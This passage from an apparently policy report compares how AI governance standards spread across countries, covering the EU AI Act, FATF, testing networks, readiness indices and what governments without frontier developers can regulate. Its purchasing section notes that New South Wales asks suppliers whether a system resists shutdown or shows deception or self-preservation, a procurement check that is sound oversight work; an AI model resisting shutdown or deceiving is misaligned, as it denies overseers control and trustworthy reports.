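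| EU AI Act | 27 states and the European Parliament | EEA decision, EU membership, or company by company | A vote; any company that complies can sell | Companies, assessors, national authorities, the AI Office | Yearly progress reports for candidates | Written rule, in part (South Korea) |
| Common Criteria | Member governments, with technical communities | By accepting certificates; issuers must pass a trial | Issuers' certificates count in 35 other countries | Issuers check one another | Test results they did not pay for | Working institution (Poland, Qatar) |
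| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | Through a national standards body | A vote on drafts | Private certifiers and accreditation bodies | Occasional workshops | Written rule, voluntary (Estonia) |
| Financial Action Task Force | About 40 members | Through a regional body | A vote on the rules | Peer reviewers | An action plan with deadlines | Changed practice (Côte d'Ivoire) |
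| Coalitions of 2026 | China, the United States, or a few European states | Signature | Little so far | Mostly nobody | Chinese training places | Endorsement |

The United States helped to shape every case except the AI Act, so the cases are not independent of one another. A change in US policy can weaken several at once.

Arrangements are easiest to join when they require the least of members, so even the longest lists of AI supporters are weak evidence of what those supporters do. Only the Task Force has both nearly worldwide reach and demanding duties. That body has existed for 37 years and can impose a penalty that governments fear.

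The parts of a standard that spread may also not be the ones that matter most for frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Other governments had taken up the AI Act's high-risk category, which sorts systems by how people use them. None had adopted by name its separate category for general-purpose models, although South Korea has something similar. The Act has therefore had more influence abroad on rules for uses such as recruitment than on rules for frontier models.

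### A readiness study of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They counted laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations if they happened between January 2024 and that date.

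The researchers grouped these facts into 22 indicators under six dimensions and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two tiers represent "relatively stable arrangements", and the percentages below show how often countries reached them.

| Dimension | Top two tiers | Most common indicator (countries of 24) | Least common indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Writing and updating standards (16) | Staff, money and rules for government's own AI (7) |
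| Monitoring and response | 44% | Tracking risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and holding joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
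| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Institutions are more common than evaluation, verification or incident reporting. There is a similar gap within individual dimensions. For example, twice as many countries take part in international bodies as share risk information and hold exercises with other countries.

Some of the gap may come from the criteria. A country can reach the top two tiers on international participation by taking part in UN work on AI, joining the ISO/IEC committee as a participating member and hosting one conference. To reach them on incident reporting, it needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and published evidence that officials have handled a real case. The incident-reporting criteria are harder to meet, so fewer countries would meet them even if governments cared equally about both areas.

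However, a larger study with different criteria points the same way. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) covered 135 countries, with data up to September 2025. They used a much broader definition of responsible AI, which includes workers' rights and the environment. They found evidence that countries were carrying out their active frameworks in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some kind of commitment, but only 28 had an independent oversight body.

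The readiness study's authorship also matters. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as European and other foreign experts. China is one of the 24 countries studied. Some indicators, such as whether developers must register their systems, suit Chinese and European regulation better than British. However, the study gives no overall scores or rankings, which leaves less room to favour any country.

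A more important limit for diffusion is that the study scores only public documents. A country gets no credit for testers who work in secret, but it can get some credit for an emergency plan that nobody has practised. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, has the same limit and acknowledges that its method measures design and readiness and does not prove that anyone is safer.

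### Members compared with outsiders

The readiness study is weak evidence about the effects of joining the testing network. Eight of its 24 countries are members, all of them rich, while 11 of the 16 non-members are poorer. Kenya, the network's poorest member, is not in the sample. Comparing members with non-members would therefore mostly mean comparing rich countries with poorer ones. The comparison would also be partly circular, because countries get credit on some indicators for joining the network or taking part in its tests.

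Schwab and colleagues allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because their sample includes Kenya as well as rich outsiders such as Switzerland and Israel. They looked for provisions in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sorting their twenty jurisdictions by network membership gives these counts:

| | Network members (9) | Others (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions in all four areas, including EU law | 8 | 3 |
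| Incident-reporting provisions of their own | 7 | 3 |
| Binding provisions of their own in any area | 6 | 5 |

Network members have covered more subjects than non-members, but the two groups look much more alike when only binding provisions are counted. The United Arab Emirates is among the five only because of rules in a Dubai financial zone. Brazil, which is outside the network, has 18 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction except the EU, which has 26.

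Even the larger gaps would not show that membership had any effect. The network's founders chose governments that already had a testing institute or wanted one, and such governments were likely to write AI rules anyway. South Korean legislators, for example, received their first AI bill four years before the network existed. Schwab and colleagues also built their definitions partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, so countries that follow those texts look more complete.

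Rules can also converge without shared membership. Sam Daws, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the World Internet Conference (2026) that EU, American and Chinese legislation is very similar on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. China has never belonged to the testing network. Its officials may have read the same research as their EU and American counterparts, or these requirements may just be obvious ones.

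Distinctive details are better evidence of copying than general resemblance. South Korea's computing threshold for extra duties is ten times the EU's, but it matches the $10^{26}$ operations in California's 2025 law on frontier models. This suggests Korea didn't simply adopt the EU's rule, though it doesn't prove Korea copied an American figure, since $10^{26}$ is a round number. Korea's extra duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and poses a severe enough risk.

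Organisers could get much stronger evidence from their own training courses. If a course had 100 places and 200 suitable applicants, they could assign places by lottery and check two years later whether the agencies admitted were testing more models than those turned away. No arrangement in the table appears to have tried this.

### Four explanations for how far a standard spreads

*Withheld benefits* fit the cases that most affected outsiders. Foreign companies follow the AI Act because they would otherwise lose European customers, and governments change their banking laws partly to stay off the grey list. The Hiroshima process offers supporters almost nothing it could take away, and hardly any companies from outside the G7 submit reports. But the benefit has to depend on meeting the standard, and it has to come soon. Pax Silica does not require model testing, and EU membership is too distant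 to speed up most candidate countries' work on AI. The testing network is the clearest exception, since its members improved their methods with only the quality of their own work at stake.

*Outside checking* fits the Task Force, whose reviewers kept South Africa on the list for almost three years after it passed its laws. It also fits the Common Criteria, where a newcomer has to show a working scheme before anyone accepts its certificates. The testing network has no inspectors, but outside checking still fits it to some extent, because three institutes ran the same test and found one another's mistakes. It does not fit ISO/IEC 42001 well, because the standard's auditors don't test how dangerous a model is. Checking does not guarantee results, since most countries the Task Force has reviewed still do badly at preventing money laundering.

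The best evidence for *technical help* comes from outside AI, where the Council of Europe's cybercrime office worked with countries that never joined its treaty. Kenya's growing role in the joint tests is a smaller example. However, Ethiopia has received other countries' Common Criteria results since 2017 without issuing its own certificates, and Britain stopped issuing them even though it had the skills to continue. Workshops have not led to company reports for the Hiroshima process either.

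China's offer of training will be a useful test of whether technical help works on its own. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described the offer as 5,000 research projects, but Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He offered them to developing countries in general, so a government may not need to join the Shanghai organisation to benefit. If the courses lead to working test teams without any reward or inspection, the case for technical help will look much stronger.

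In their forewords to Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp and Vilas Dhar disagree about what developing countries most lack. Opp, of the UN Development Programme, attributes their low scores largely to shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff, though he also mentions bargaining power. Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks weak bargaining power is the main problem. He points out that Peru has written a broad AI law, and argues that such countries are held back by dependence on foreign technology they cannot yet replace, not by a lack of legal skill. If he is right, teaching regulators what to ask suppliers won't give them the power to get answers.

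*A say in drafting* predicts adoption worst of the four. The United States got much of what it wanted in the Council of Europe's treaty but has not ratified it. Côte d'Ivoire had no vote of its own on the Task Force's rules but changed its institutions to meet them. South Korea borrowed from the AI Act although it had no say in it. The best example of a say going together with adoption is Australia's endorsement of the testing network guidance that it helped to write. A say does change the content. The joint tests included frauds that matter in Kenya because Kenyans wrote them.

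We can't separate these explanations with seven cases, because several of them tend to apply at once to the arrangements that got furthest. The Task Force, for example, has both a feared penalty and repeated inspections, so we can't tell from its record what either would do alone. I think governments often write a rule because of a benefit, while whether an institution can apply it depends on money and skilled people. Checks then make it harder for a government to write a rule without applying it.

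### The rule-taker objection

Critics say that these arrangements turn wider members into rule-takers, who bear the burden of standards they had no part in writing. The evidence largely supports them. Adams and colleagues estimate that the AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition. In the same index, 58% of the policy areas covered by active frameworks in the Global North had binding rules, compared with 22% in the Global South. None of the 11 observer states in the Council of Europe's negotiations was African. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

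This resentment is part of the Shanghai organisation's appeal. Cameroon is one of its founders, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, told the Shanghai conference that emerging economies must contribute to AI and not merely consume it, Xinhua reported. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, Zeng (2026) argues that existing bodies have too often marginalised the Global South and presents the new organisation as China's answer. Whether poorer members gain real influence will depend on its voting rules.

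The usual argument for small groups is that they can act before everyone agrees. The G7 finished its code in October 2023. Brookings notes that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, held its first session in the summer of 2026. Kerry and colleagues add that many overlapping groups create natural experiments, in which some efforts fail and others do better than expected. They consider a central global body premature, but accept that poorer countries need better access to the standards bodies so that standards are legitimate and fit different needs.

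Speed is a good reason to let a few governments write the first version of a standard, but a much weaker reason to let them control later versions. The testing network still has its original ten members after two years, and only the G7 can change the Hiroshima code. Experiments are also of little use unless somebody compares the results, and wider members may suffer when they fail.

How much it matters that wider members have no vote when a standard is written depends on the standard. A country loses little by copying a sound method for splitting test questions into three sets, and can drop the method if it fails. It loses more by adopting someone else's view of which risks are acceptable, or a grading system that works badly in its main language. Core groups could reasonably write testing methods quickly and give wider members a vote at the first revision, when they would have experience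 with the methods. Wider members should have a vote from the start on standards that settle how much risk people must live with.

### What wider adoption can change when developers sit in two countries

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the remaining governments have the least influence over *training*. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than one in three provisions on risk assessment applied before a model's release. In binding law, they found a duty on model developers to evaluate their models only in the EU and perhaps South Korea. (Their abstract counts just the EU, while their detailed findings include a South Korean article.)

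There is also disagreement about whether the EU's rules change what developers do elsewhere. That probably depends on what a rule requires, since a developer can limit paperwork to European customers but would rarely want to train a separate model for them.

Smaller countries could have more influence on training if they demanded the same change. Suppose a change to training would cost a developer $200 million, and the developer makes $50 million in profit in each of six countries. If only one country demanded the change, the developer would leave that country. If all six demanded it, leaving would lose the developer $300 million, so it should comply. If they demanded six different changes at $200 million each, it would leave all six. This is probably the best argument for spreading identical standards among countries with no developer of their own.

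Governments can do much more about *deployment*, because the bank, hospital or platform that uses a model is usually within their reach. Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on this. Most of the twenty already do. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 concern a use of AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Rules on use can reduce fraud or unfair hiring, but they are a weak defence against the worst dangers, since one prohibition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks. (The study leaves out defence and national security law, where there may be more.)

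*Purchasing* lets a government set conditions for foreign developers without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to show, through check sheets, that they have tested it. It also requires a check before release and another after a major update, which partly addresses the problem of models changing after certification. New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These conditions bind only suppliers that want the contract. But a ministry in Kenya or Peru could copy such questions almost word for word, and suppliers that had already answered them would have little reason to refuse.

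*Incident reporting* may gain most from wider adoption, because a failure can show up first in any country. Suppose a medical model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 uses, and 20 countries each use it 50,000 times. Most would see it once or not at all, and might dismiss it as bad luck. Together they would see about ten cases and probably notice the pattern. At present nobody would combine the cases. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, of which only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. None created a body to combine reports about different developers' models.

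Local testers can find problems that developers miss, particularly in languages the developers know poorly. The developer of a closed model decides whether to fix those problems, but local engineers can add a safeguard to an open-weight model themselves. A fix made in Kenya would also work in Tanzania if both countries use the same weights.

A test changes little if nobody has to act on it. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues have an evaluation body, and only the EU's can enforce anything. The other ten governments could fix part of this without an international agreement by refusing to buy models that fail their own institutes' tests. That would protect their hospitals and tax offices, but if a rejected model is open, a criminal abroad could still download it and remove its safeguards.
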